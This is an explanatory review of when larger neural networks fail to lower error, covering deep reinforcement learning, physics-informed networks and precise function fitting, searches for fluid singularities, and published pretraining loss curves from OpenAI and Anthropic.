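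The evidence for that is indirect. A 25% increase in the number of samples is small, and the study did not test the limits of the architecture separately. A network that used smaller patches of the grid and had the system's symmetries built in did reach a lower V. By the power law, the original design would need about 40 layers to match it, far more than the depth at which the law failed. Higher accuracy is therefore possible on this task, but because the comparison changed the architecture, it cannot show whether the original design could have reached that accuracy.

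An unlucky start is a less likely cause, because the reported V was the best of three runs. The training settings are a more plausible cause, because Rende and colleagues describe only one learning rate and one training length, 10,000 steps, and report no retuning for the deeper networks. Trying several learning rates at 12, 16 and 20 layers, or starting a 20-layer network from a trained 12-layer one, would test their suspicion more directly.

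### Deep networks in reinforcement learning

Larger networks have often done worse in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Many methods train a network to predict the total future reward. In temporal-difference learning, the target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the network's own prediction for the next situation, so the targets change as the network learns. If the reward is 1 and the next prediction is 10, the target is about 11, but if further training raises that prediction to 12, the target becomes about 13.

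In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues separated the effect of changing targets from the rest of reinforcement learning by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They varied the depth and width of the final layers. With fixed labels, shallow and deep networks both fitted the data well. When they reshuffled the labels from time to time, shallow networks partly recovered after each change, but deep ones collapsed and their gradients shrank.

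The same happened to agents playing Atari video games. As the networks got deeper, scores and gradients collapsed together and more units became inactive. Feeding the features extracted from the image directly to every later layer prevented the collapse. So did keeping the architecture and using an optimiser that approximates curvature, as Shampoo does. An agent with both changes beat the original in 90% of 57 games, with a median improvement of 83%. Each change worked on its own, which is good evidence that the deep networks had the capacity to play well and that training had failed.

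Widening a network can also hurt performance. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that widening only the first layer after the image-processing part lowered performance almost as much as enlarging the whole network. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), networks that predict future reward did much worse with 33 million and 139 million parameters than with 3 million, and the collapse was clearest in networks without residual connections.

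In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains from depth by changing what the network learns. In their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, the network learns to tell whether a future situation comes from the same attempt as a given action or from another attempt. The targets no longer depend on the network's own predictions. The networks also had residual connections and normalisation in every layer.

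Networks of up to 64 layers spent 2 to 5 times as long near the goal as the usual four-layer networks in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as long in some large mazes and over 50 times as long in some tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked. In a maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, but the part that chooses actions had to stay at 512 because making it deeper caused its loss to explode at the start of training.

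Deeper networks also collected better data because they explored better. To separate this effect from that of their greater capacity, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped only when the data covered enough of the task. Depth brought little or no benefit when the agent learned from a fixed dataset, and it either didn't help or hurt performance with the temporal-difference methods they tried.

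Later work got similar gains with fewer layers. In *ANCRe* (2026), rearranging the residual connections let a 16-layer network match or beat a standard 64-layer one on four of these tasks. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trained the network on sequences of three actions instead of single actions, and two layers then did about as well on a difficult maze as 16 had before. On the humanoid task, training on sequences still worked better than training on single actions as the networks got deeper.

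## Function fitting and differential equations, where size often does not lower the floor

Fitting a known formula is one of the strictest tests of training. The targets contain no noise, so the irreducible error is zero, and the experimenter can generate as many examples as needed. Only the rounding of 64-bit numbers limits the accuracy, to a relative error of around 10^(−16). Networks trained in the usual way often stop at 10^(−4) or worse, and larger ones often do no better. The same happens when networks are trained to solve differential equations, such as those for fluids, heat and waves.

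### How a PINN learns to satisfy an equation

A differential equation relates a function to its own slopes. For example,

du/dx = u + x, with u(0) = 0

has the solution u = e^x − x − 1. A PINN puts a network in place of u, with x as its input. A program can calculate the network's slope with respect to x in much the same way as backpropagation calculates slopes with respect to weights. The residual is the amount by which the network violates the equation at a point:

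r(x) = du/dx − u − x

Training minimises the average of r(x)² over many values of x, plus a penalty for missing the condition at x = 0. The exact solution makes this loss zero, but training does not require knowing that solution in advance. Equations in both time and space need further penalties for the starting state and the edges of the region.

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) divides a PINN's error into the standard approximation, estimation and optimisation parts. The estimation error arises because the loss evaluates the equation at a limited number of points. Adding points requires only more computation, so a shortage of data rarely explains why a PINN stalls.

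### What width should achieve

For a large class of functions, known as Barron functions, the approximation error of a network with one hidden layer of m units is at most proportional to m^(−1/2). The square root comes from a sampling argument. If the target is an average over infinitely many possible units, then averaging m units drawn independently at random approximates it with an error that shrinks as 1/√m. With one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the parameter count grows in proportion to m, so the scaling exponent is 0.5 whether size is measured in units or parameters. Going from 16 units to 1,024 should then cut the error to an eighth. For very smooth functions of one variable, the error can fall faster.

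This argument shows only that good weights exist. Zeng and Gu (2025), in *Optimization and generalization analysis for two-layer physics-informed neural networks without over-parametrization*, also studied whether training finds them. For Poisson's equation, which describes steady heat flow among other things, they proved that stochastic gradient descent brings the average training loss below a chosen target if the network is wide enough. The required width depends on the target and the equation, but not on the number of training points. In earlier proofs, the required width grew with the number of points. One of them, for the heat equation, implied about 10^8 units for 10,000 points. In practice, a network with 60 units had solved a two-dimensional Poisson problem to an error of about 1%.

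The new theorem applies to PINNs with a single hidden layer, where training changes only the incoming weights, and it requires a suitable learning rate and number of steps. It therefore shows that this kind of PINN has no unavoidable error floor, but it does not guarantee that a fixed training recipe will work at every width.

### Chaudhry's test of width

Chaudhry trained PINNs with one hidden layer of 16 to 1,024 units, each for 25,000 epochs with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. An easy Poisson equation served as a benchmark. The other three equations were nonlinear: the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation for solitary waves, the Sine-Gordon equation for another kind of wave, and the Allen–Cahn equation for the boundaries between two phases of a material. Each nonlinear equation had seven levels of difficulty. Chaudhry trained every combination of settings from five random starts, for a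 total of 1,540 networks.

The table gives the width exponents that Chaudhry fitted, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Equation | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.43 |
| KdV | −0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Sine-Gordon | −0.32 ± 0.07 | −0.14 ± 0.34 |
| Allen–Cahn | −0.37 ± 0.08 | −0.02 ± 0.11 |

An exponent of −0.32 means the error grows almost fourfold between 16 and 1,024 units. None of the fitted values is near 0.5, although the interval for tanh on the Poisson equation nearly reaches 0.5.

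The ReLU results are poor evidence about size, though they look the most dramatic. A ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero at practically every point used to evaluate the equation's part of the loss. The Poisson equation here is −u″ = sin(πx). With u″ = 0, that part of the loss is the average of sin²(πx), which is one half whatever the weights are, so training cannot reduce it. The ReLU networks ended with a relative error of about 100% at every width.

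The other three equations also contain second or third derivatives, which vanish in the same way, so a ReLU network that trained perfectly would satisfy the wrong equation. A wider network might fit that wrong equation more closely and end up farther from the true solution. The missing derivatives would also explain why the ReLU networks had lower errors on the harder versions of the Allen–Cahn equation, a result that Chaudhry singles out as an exception. In those versions, the second derivative is multiplied by a smaller number, D, so losing that term should matter less. Chaudhry mentions the problem with the second derivative but attributes the failure to spectral bias, the slow learning of fine detail.

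The tanh networks don't have this defect, but their results vary more than the averages suggest. At the four mildest levels of the Sine-Gordon equation, the exponents lay between −0.38 and −0.48 with intervals that excluded zero, so error grew roughly sixfold with width. At the second-hardest level, the exponent was +0.94, and wider networks did much better. On KdV, width made no difference at any level, but the fitted relative error was above 50% at a hardness of 1. Networks of every size failed there, so the result provides little evidence about whether large ones fail more.

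The learning rate could explain the rise for tanh. The changes from one Adam step can add up across the units, so at Chaudhry's learning rate a single step could shift the output by about 0.016 in a network with 16 units and by about 1 in a network with 1,024. The Poisson solution peaks at only about 0.1. The μP rules would lower the learning rate for the outgoing weights in proportion to width, but Chaudhry kept it the same.

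A learning rate that is too high for wide networks would raise their error most visibly on easy problems, where narrow networks reach a low error. The mild Sine-Gordon results fit this pattern. Chaudhry concludes that optimisation, not capacity, is the bottleneck, which is probably right because a wide network can represent any function a narrow one can. But the experiment does not show whether wide PINNs are inherently hard to optimise or the learning rate was badly scaled for them. Searching over learning rates at each width, as Metz did for image classifiers, would distinguish the two.

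### Floors in plain function fitting

Ordinary function fitting avoids the complications of derivatives. Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, fitted the smooth curve sin(2x + 1) + 0.2e^(1.3x) from 300 exact points, using a network with three hidden layers of 20 tanh units. The loss fell quickly for about 5,000 steps and then almost stopped falling, leaving a typical error of about 10^(−4).

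They then varied one thing at a time, with eight random starts for each setting. Adding units or layers left the error unchanged. More data lowered it slightly, but by less than the variation between random starts. L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent slopes, reached the same level sooner than Adam and then stopped improving. The error has a clear floor that neither capacity nor data explains.

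Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022), in *Precision Machine Learning*, measured the error due to training by comparing ReLU networks with linear interpolation, which joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. For a function of one variable, a network with one ReLU unit per corner can reproduce the interpolated curve exactly. The trained networks placed their corners badly and had higher errors than interpolation with the same number of parameters, so the whole difference was optimisation error.

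Another of their examples shows that a falling curve can consist almost entirely of optimisation error. The target was x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, a function of six variables. Four smooth hidden units can multiply two numbers as accurately as one likes, using the identity

(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

Each unit's activation curve looks like a parabola over a short enough range, so units with tiny inputs can approximate the squares. Twelve units are enough for all three products. When Michaud and colleagues used more than twelve, the error kept falling smoothly but stayed at least ten orders of magnitude above the limit set by 64-bit arithmetic. If the inputs shrink by a factor of 1,000, the outgoing weights must grow by a factor of a million to compensate, and ordinary training does not find that combination. Extra units helped even though the task did not require them, as in the 1996 experiments of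 Lawrence and colleagues.

### Why networks learn fine detail slowly

Wang and Lai's first network left an error that was a rapid ripple. Spectral bias is the tendency of gradient descent to learn the slow, broad variations of a function (its low frequencies) long before the rapid ones. The lecture notes illustrate it with a target that is the sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The waves have equal heights, so the order in which a network learns them depends on their frequency.

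The equation that Du and colleagues used to follow a network's predictions shows one reason for the bias. Suppose that correcting the prediction at either of two neighbouring inputs moves the other prediction by 99% as much. If both predictions are too low by the same amount, each correction helps the other, and the error shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. If one is too low and the other too high by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel, and the error shrinks at a rate of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is 199 times slower. Ripples shrink slowly because they are errors that change sign between nearby inputs. In the ill-conditioned valley, smooth errors lie along the steep directions and ripples along the flat ones.

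Wang and Lai give a second reason, the size of the weights. A wave with frequency f and height 1 has slopes of up to 2πf, or about 35 if f is 5.5. A tanh unit computes tanh(wx + b), whose steepest slope is w. Weights usually start around 1 or smaller, so many in the first layer have to grow to around 35 to follow the wave. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam would need at least 34,000 steps in the same direction to get them there. Each tanh unit also only rises or only falls, so the network has to combine many units to produce many ripples.

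One test of this explanation used wavy curves with 300 data points each. An ordinary network fitted the slowest curve well, missed parts of a faster one, and failed completely on the fastest, whose main frequency was 5.5. Enlarging the first layer's starting weights and replacing its tanh with a sine together produced a good fit, though neither change was enough alone. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the fit improved without more units.

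Enlarging the weights can cause overfitting. When Wang and Lai multiplied them by too large a factor, the training loss became very small, but the network oscillated wildly between the data points. They recommend about ten data points for each period of the wave.

### Fitting what the first network missed

If a network has trouble with small, rapid ripples, a second network can learn them. Wang and Lai train the first network as usual and subtract its output from the target. They divide this leftover error by its typical size, so the second network fits values of about 1 instead of 0.0001. They also set the second network's first-layer weights to suit the main frequency of the leftover error. To get the final prediction, they scale the second network's output back down and add it to the first's. They can repeat the procedure with a third and a fourth network.

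Two networks trained in stages, with about 2,400 weights in total, reached a loss of about 10^(−14), while a single network with about 2,700 weights stopped at about 10^(−8). The lower loss came with fewer weights, so the floor depended on the training procedure. With four networks and 64-bit arithmetic, the error approached 10^(−16). According to fitted curves, reaching an error of 10^(−10) takes about 330,000 steps with staged training and about 10^10 steps with one network.

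Each stage of training leaves an error that oscillates faster, which the next network must fit. In function fitting, the error's main frequency rose about tenfold for every millionfold reduction in its size. After three stages the frequency had reached about 150, and the fourth network needed at least 2,830 training points. Staged training therefore removes the optimisation floor but requires more data.

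The error of a PINN cannot be measured directly because the true solution is unknown, so Wang and Lai estimate it from the residual of the equation. Differentiating a ripple of frequency f multiplies its height by about 2πf, so for an equation with first derivatives the error is smaller than the residual by that factor. On an equation like the example above, the ripple in the error had a frequency of about 1.5 and the residual was about ten times the error, as expected. The correction is also easier to find than the original solution. It is so small that its square is negligible, so it nearly always satisfies a linear equation even when the original equation is nonlinear. Three stages solved a diffusion equation to about 10^(−11), seven orders of magnitude better than a single network.

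Spectral bias did not account for every remaining error. In one problem, the PINN had to find an unknown constant as well as a function. After two stages, the largest remaining error was smooth, because the constant was off by about 10^(−12). A third network, designed to fit ripples, removed them but barely changed the total error. Adding a smooth network alongside it lowered the error by another three orders of magnitude.

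### Optimisers that follow the flat directions

The other remedy targets ill-conditioning directly. Michaud and colleagues trained a tanh network of width 40 to imitate one of width 3, then calculated the Hessian. A few directions were steep and most were nearly flat, and the gradient pointed mainly along the steep ones. They compare this landscape to a canyon, where Adam tends to bounce between the walls instead of moving along the bottom.

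BFGS, a method related to L-BFGS, estimates the whole Hessian from successive gradients and uses it to choose each direction, then searches along that direction for the best step size. On polynomials of one variable, it reduced the error to about 10^(−7), where rounding errors prevented further progress. Michaud and colleagues then removed the steep directions from the gradient and moved only along the flat ones, which reduced the error by a further factor of more than two. This small gain confirms that moving along the flat directions could still lower the error.

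Training a second network on the rescaled leftover error helped much more, lowering the error by five to six orders of magnitude, to about 10^(−14) in the best cases. The comparison used networks with a combined width of 40 and tried Adam at several learning rates. The staged method sometimes beat even well-tuned Adam by eight orders of magnitude, so a poor learning rate cannot explain the floor in these small networks. The same may not hold for Chaudhry's wide networks.

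These results seem to conflict with Wang and Lai's finding that L-BFGS stopped at the same level as Adam. This may be because L-BFGS keeps only a short history of slopes, while BFGS maintains a full table, and because Wang and Lai began with 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to only about one part in 10 million. A curvature-based optimiser compares slopes that differ very little, so it reaches the limit of this precision early. Rescaling the leftover error avoids this problem as well as the spectral one, so the success of staged training does not prove that spectral bias is the only cause.

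BFGS and the second network both helped much less on functions with more inputs. On the six-variable function, together they reduced the error only from about 10^(−2) to 10^(−4). BFGS also maintains a full matrix, which is practical only for small networks.

### Searching for singularities in fluids

The most demanding use of these methods has been in mathematics. A singularity is a point where an initially smooth solution develops infinite values or slopes in finite time. A stable singularity still forms if the starting state changes slightly, whereas any disturbance diverts the solution from an unstable one. A simulation that moves forward in time therefore tends to miss unstable singularities, because its rounding errors act as disturbances.

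Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and several universities, avoided moving forward in time. They looked for solutions that keep the same shape while shrinking towards the singularity. If it occurs at time 1, such a solution has the form

u(x, t) = (1 − t)^k × Φ(y), with y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ)

where λ sets how fast the pattern shrinks and k follows from λ. In these coordinates Φ does not change with time, so a PINN only has to find one fixed shape and the right value of λ. The team built known symmetries and the behaviour far from the singularity into the network, which also steered it away from useless solutions.

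Adam and L-BFGS were not accurate enough, so the team used the full Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which was practical because the networks had between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of parameters. On a simplified one-dimensional fluid model (CCF), this reduced the largest residual to about 10^(−8) in roughly three hours on one processor. A second network, trained on the first network's remaining error, lowered it to about 10^(−13). For the Boussinesq equations, which describe flows driven by differences in density, an earlier PINN had an error of about 10^(−3), and the new residuals were between 10^(−8) and 10^(−7).

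| Work | Problem | One network | With further networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Functions of one variable | 10^(−7), BFGS | 10^(−14), two networks |
| Michaud and colleagues | Function of six variables | 10^(−2), Adam | 10^(−4), two networks and BFGS |
| Wang and Lai | Functions of one variable | 10^(−4), Adam | 10^(−16), four networks |
| Wang and Lai | Diffusion equation | 10^(−4) | 10^(−11), three networks |
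| Wang and colleagues | CCF fluid model | 10^(−8), Gauss-Newton | 10^(−13), two networks |

The last row gives the largest residual and the others give typical errors, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, in every row a change in training lowered the error by at least two orders of magnitude, and in most by five or more. The singularity work shows that small networks can be extremely accurate, but it did not vary network size systematically, so it does not show how large networks would behave under the same training.

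One of the CCF solutions had such sharp gradients that the residual stayed at about 10^(−7). Researchers had often blamed local minima for this kind of failure. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) adds gradient normalisation to the same optimiser and staged training, and reports near-machine precision on such solutions. If a local minimum did cause the failure, better normalisation could remove it.

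A PINN can also fail with a loss of zero. Many fluid equations have a trivial solution, such as a fluid at rest, which satisfies them exactly but is of no interest. In *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026), Anima Anandkumar describes convergence to a trivial solution as a common failure in the search for singularities of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Neither a larger network nor a better optimiser would help, because the trivial solution is already a global minimum. Anandkumar's team added constraints to push the PINN away from this solution and found a candidate singularity in a fluid without walls or outside forces. They then converted the result to splines, curves made of joined polynomials, to get tight error bounds.

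The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the candidate promising and apparently stable in numerical tests, but noted that its stability had not yet been rigorously proved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that an internal OpenAI system proved that singularities can form in the related Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity.

### Simulations in which larger networks did better

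Larger networks do reach lower error in other scientific tasks. A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) measured test error against parameter count in networks that learn from simulations of physical systems. Some networks corrected the output of a fast but coarse numerical solver, and others predicted the system's behaviour without a solver. The group averaged its results over 8 to 20 training runs for each size and setup, and trained more than 800 models for the correction experiments.

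Error fell roughly as N^(−1/3) for correction and N^(−1/4) for prediction, where N is the number of parameters, and the rates were similar across physical systems and architectures. Results published for Poseidon, a larger transformer model for such simulations, looked closer to N^(−1/6). At these three rates, halving the error would take 8, 16 and 64 times as many parameters, respectively. The group considers the rates poor compared with those of classical solvers and recommends combining neural networks with such solvers, but the rates are clearly faster than those Chaudhry found, where the exponents were near zero.

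These networks learned from examples of correct solutions, so they avoided the difficulty of satisfying an equation through their derivatives, as Chaudhry's network had to. The simulations are also far more complicated than a smooth curve of one variable, so a network of moderate size is more likely to be limited by its capacity before its error falls to the level where training stalls.

Michaud and colleagues saw a similar contrast within one set of experiments. Interpolation beat ReLU networks on functions of one or two variables. With more variables, the networks usually did better, and their error at first fell roughly as 1/N regardless of the number of inputs. The error of linear interpolation falls as N^(−2/d) for d inputs, which is only N^(−1/3) for six. The networks seem to gain by splitting a formula into steps that each combine two numbers. Networks with that structure built in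 scaled about the same way and were slightly more accurate. In the largest networks, however, error fell more slowly than with interpolation, even on functions of many variables, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to optimisation error.

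## Whether the largest language models have stalled

The largest language models are harder to study than networks that fit a curve because their developers rarely publish parameter counts or training curves. Outsiders have had to judge from finished products whether size still helps, and from late 2024 many concluded that it no longer did.

The argument is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Scaling laws for language models describe this stage. Developers follow it with post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Post-training can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

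### The case for a stall

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a December 2024 talk that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He blamed the supply of text, saying, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about two months later, and TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) treats that model's diminishing returns as a sign of the limits of scaling.

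GPT-4.5 seemed to be a direct test of whether a larger model would be better. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes an OpenAI employee who called it "(probably) the largest model in the world". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that its pretraining used ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. He found the improvement limited for such an increase, but recalled that people had also struggled to find single prompts that clearly showed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. The model was also slow, taking 112 seconds to complete one of Willison's requests.

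Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of scaling, was harsher. He grouped GPT-4.5 with Grok 3, a similarly large model from xAI, and argued that the industry had spent about half a trillion dollars on the scaling hypothesis with little to show for it. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* was milder, arguing that scaling was continuing but that pretraining alone would not bring the same level of breakthroughs as before.

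These complaints are mostly about value for money. A power law predicts shrinking gains, so a product can disappoint even if the loss is still falling as predicted. Checking that prediction requires the loss itself, which OpenAI did not publish until November 2026.

### The losses OpenAI and Anthropic published

In the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for safety standards. He gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen. Base models are the networks after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

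The first two figures below appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
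| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra took less than two years, but would have taken more than five at the slower rate.

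Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Its loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It fell to 0.250 by April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Loss therefore fell by an average of about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and about 0.04 a year afterwards. Much of that speed-up comes from the unreleased models. METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been flatter beforehand.

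In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining never stopped improving. The figures support that, although improvement at OpenAI was very slow for about three years.

### How GPT-4.5 compares with the trend

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the larger model predicted text better. It came out almost two years after GPT-4. At the trend rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.04 in that time. It actually fell by 0.034, so GPT-4.5 was close to the trend for its release date.

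GPT-4.5 looks weaker when judged by its computation. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times as much computation, divided optimally between parameters and tokens, removes about a third of the loss above the irreducible error. For GPT-4.5's reduction of 0.034 to match that, GPT-4's loss would have to be about 0.10 above the irreducible error, which would put the irreducible error on OpenAI's code at about 0.81. OpenAI's later models have reached losses well below 0.81, so the irreducible error must be lower, and GPT-4.5 gained less than the formula predicts.

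This estimate is very rough. The formula's exponents come from web text and 2022 training methods. The level that a growing network approaches on OpenAI's code also depends on how much similar code is in its training data, so that level could have been higher in 2025 than it is now.

GPT-4.5's benchmark results were respectable for a model without much reinforcement learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one number. On Anthropic's internal version of it, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and GPT-4o, which was nine months older, scored 127, a gain of about 13 points a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve by 16.6 points a year. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this pace roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, which implies about 8 points a year before then. If the two versions of the index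 have similar scales, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o faster than that earlier pace.

The pace had doubled because of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, OpenAI's o1, scored 142.5 and was already available when GPT-4.5 came out. GPT-4.5 therefore seemed disappointing for the amount of computation it used, even though it had improved on earlier non-reasoning models.

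Defenders of pretraining replied that pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites open-source experiments in which reinforcement learning worked much better on models with more pretraining. A reader of the post added that comparisons between model generations are unreliable without access to the base models, because post-training had also improved between generations and might have targeted the tests.

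### Objections to the loss figures

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that the published figures may not allow for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If it needed 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 on the old tokeniser, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.033 instead of 0.006. An uncorrected change would make the slow years look slower than they were, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

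The test sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy sample lowers all the losses together and changes the curve's shape much less. Anthropic's faster fall in 2026, on different data, is further evidence that the change at OpenAI was real.

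Critics have also objected to the use of code alone. Recent models train on more code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with public weights, using code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and corrected for differences between tokenisers. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, so code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general, at least for public models. OpenAI could still have shifted its training towards code more sharply than the developers of those models did.

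Another objection is that the numbers are correct but the apparent acceleration is misleading. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, then fixed the problems and applied all the improvements its researchers had made in the meantime, using computing power that had built up. If so, the sharp bend came from clearing a backlog, not from research suddenly becoming seven times faster.

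gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as established fact. It fits the timing, and a backlog at one company would explain why Anthropic's curve bends less. It also suggests a longer average as the better measure of progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the unreleased model of November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.05 a year. thezvi nevertheless expects progress to keep accelerating, and nine months of data cannot settle that.

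### Why a curve by date says little about size

Both companies' curves are plotted against date, and neither company gives its models' parameter counts. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. A test for an error floor would also need parameter counts and the amount of training text.

OpenAI may have made few attempts at a larger network in the slow years. GPT-4o and o1 have the same published loss, 0.904, and a later reasoning model, o3, has 0.902. These close values suggest that all three were built on the same base model or very similar ones. The shared loss of 0.279 suggests the same about three of Anthropic's Sonnet models. A series of releases built on one base model flattens the curve without any larger network having failed.

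OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was probably not a step up in scale either. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI, this was because extra spending on post-training brought better returns, and OpenAI could not yet scale post-training up to the level of GPT-4.5's computation. thezvi notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But GPT-4.5, the one model in between that OpenAI clearly made much larger, had a lower loss than the models before it.

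Two models in Anthropic's data come closer to a comparison by size. According to 凤凰网, four Claude models went through post-training in the same period, and their base models got larger and stronger from Haiku 5.5 through Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 had a lower loss than the smaller Opus 5.5 (0.237 compared with 0.243), but two results from models of undisclosed size are weak evidence for a trend.

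Size seems to account for less than half of the recent improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post accompanying Anthropic's curve, Jared Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed.

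However, the effects of algorithms and size are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods bring little or no benefit in small training runs and more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a design that saves 10% of the computation in a small run is four times as efficient as the standard design when the run is 100,000 times larger. If a developer adopts such a design and enlarges its models at the same time, neither change alone accounts for the improvement.

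### Lower loss and better results on tasks

A model's loss and its usefulness can change independently. The table gives base-model losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

| Model | Loss on its developer's own data | Capability score |
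|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Kaplan attributes such gaps to large-scale reinforcement learning and concludes that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum level of ability but not a maximum (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

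Ivanov also estimated that the index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss among the 19 public models, which had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The best public models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress did not require better prediction of text. The uncertainty range for that share is wide, from 35% to 75%, and the share could differ at companies that keep their models private.

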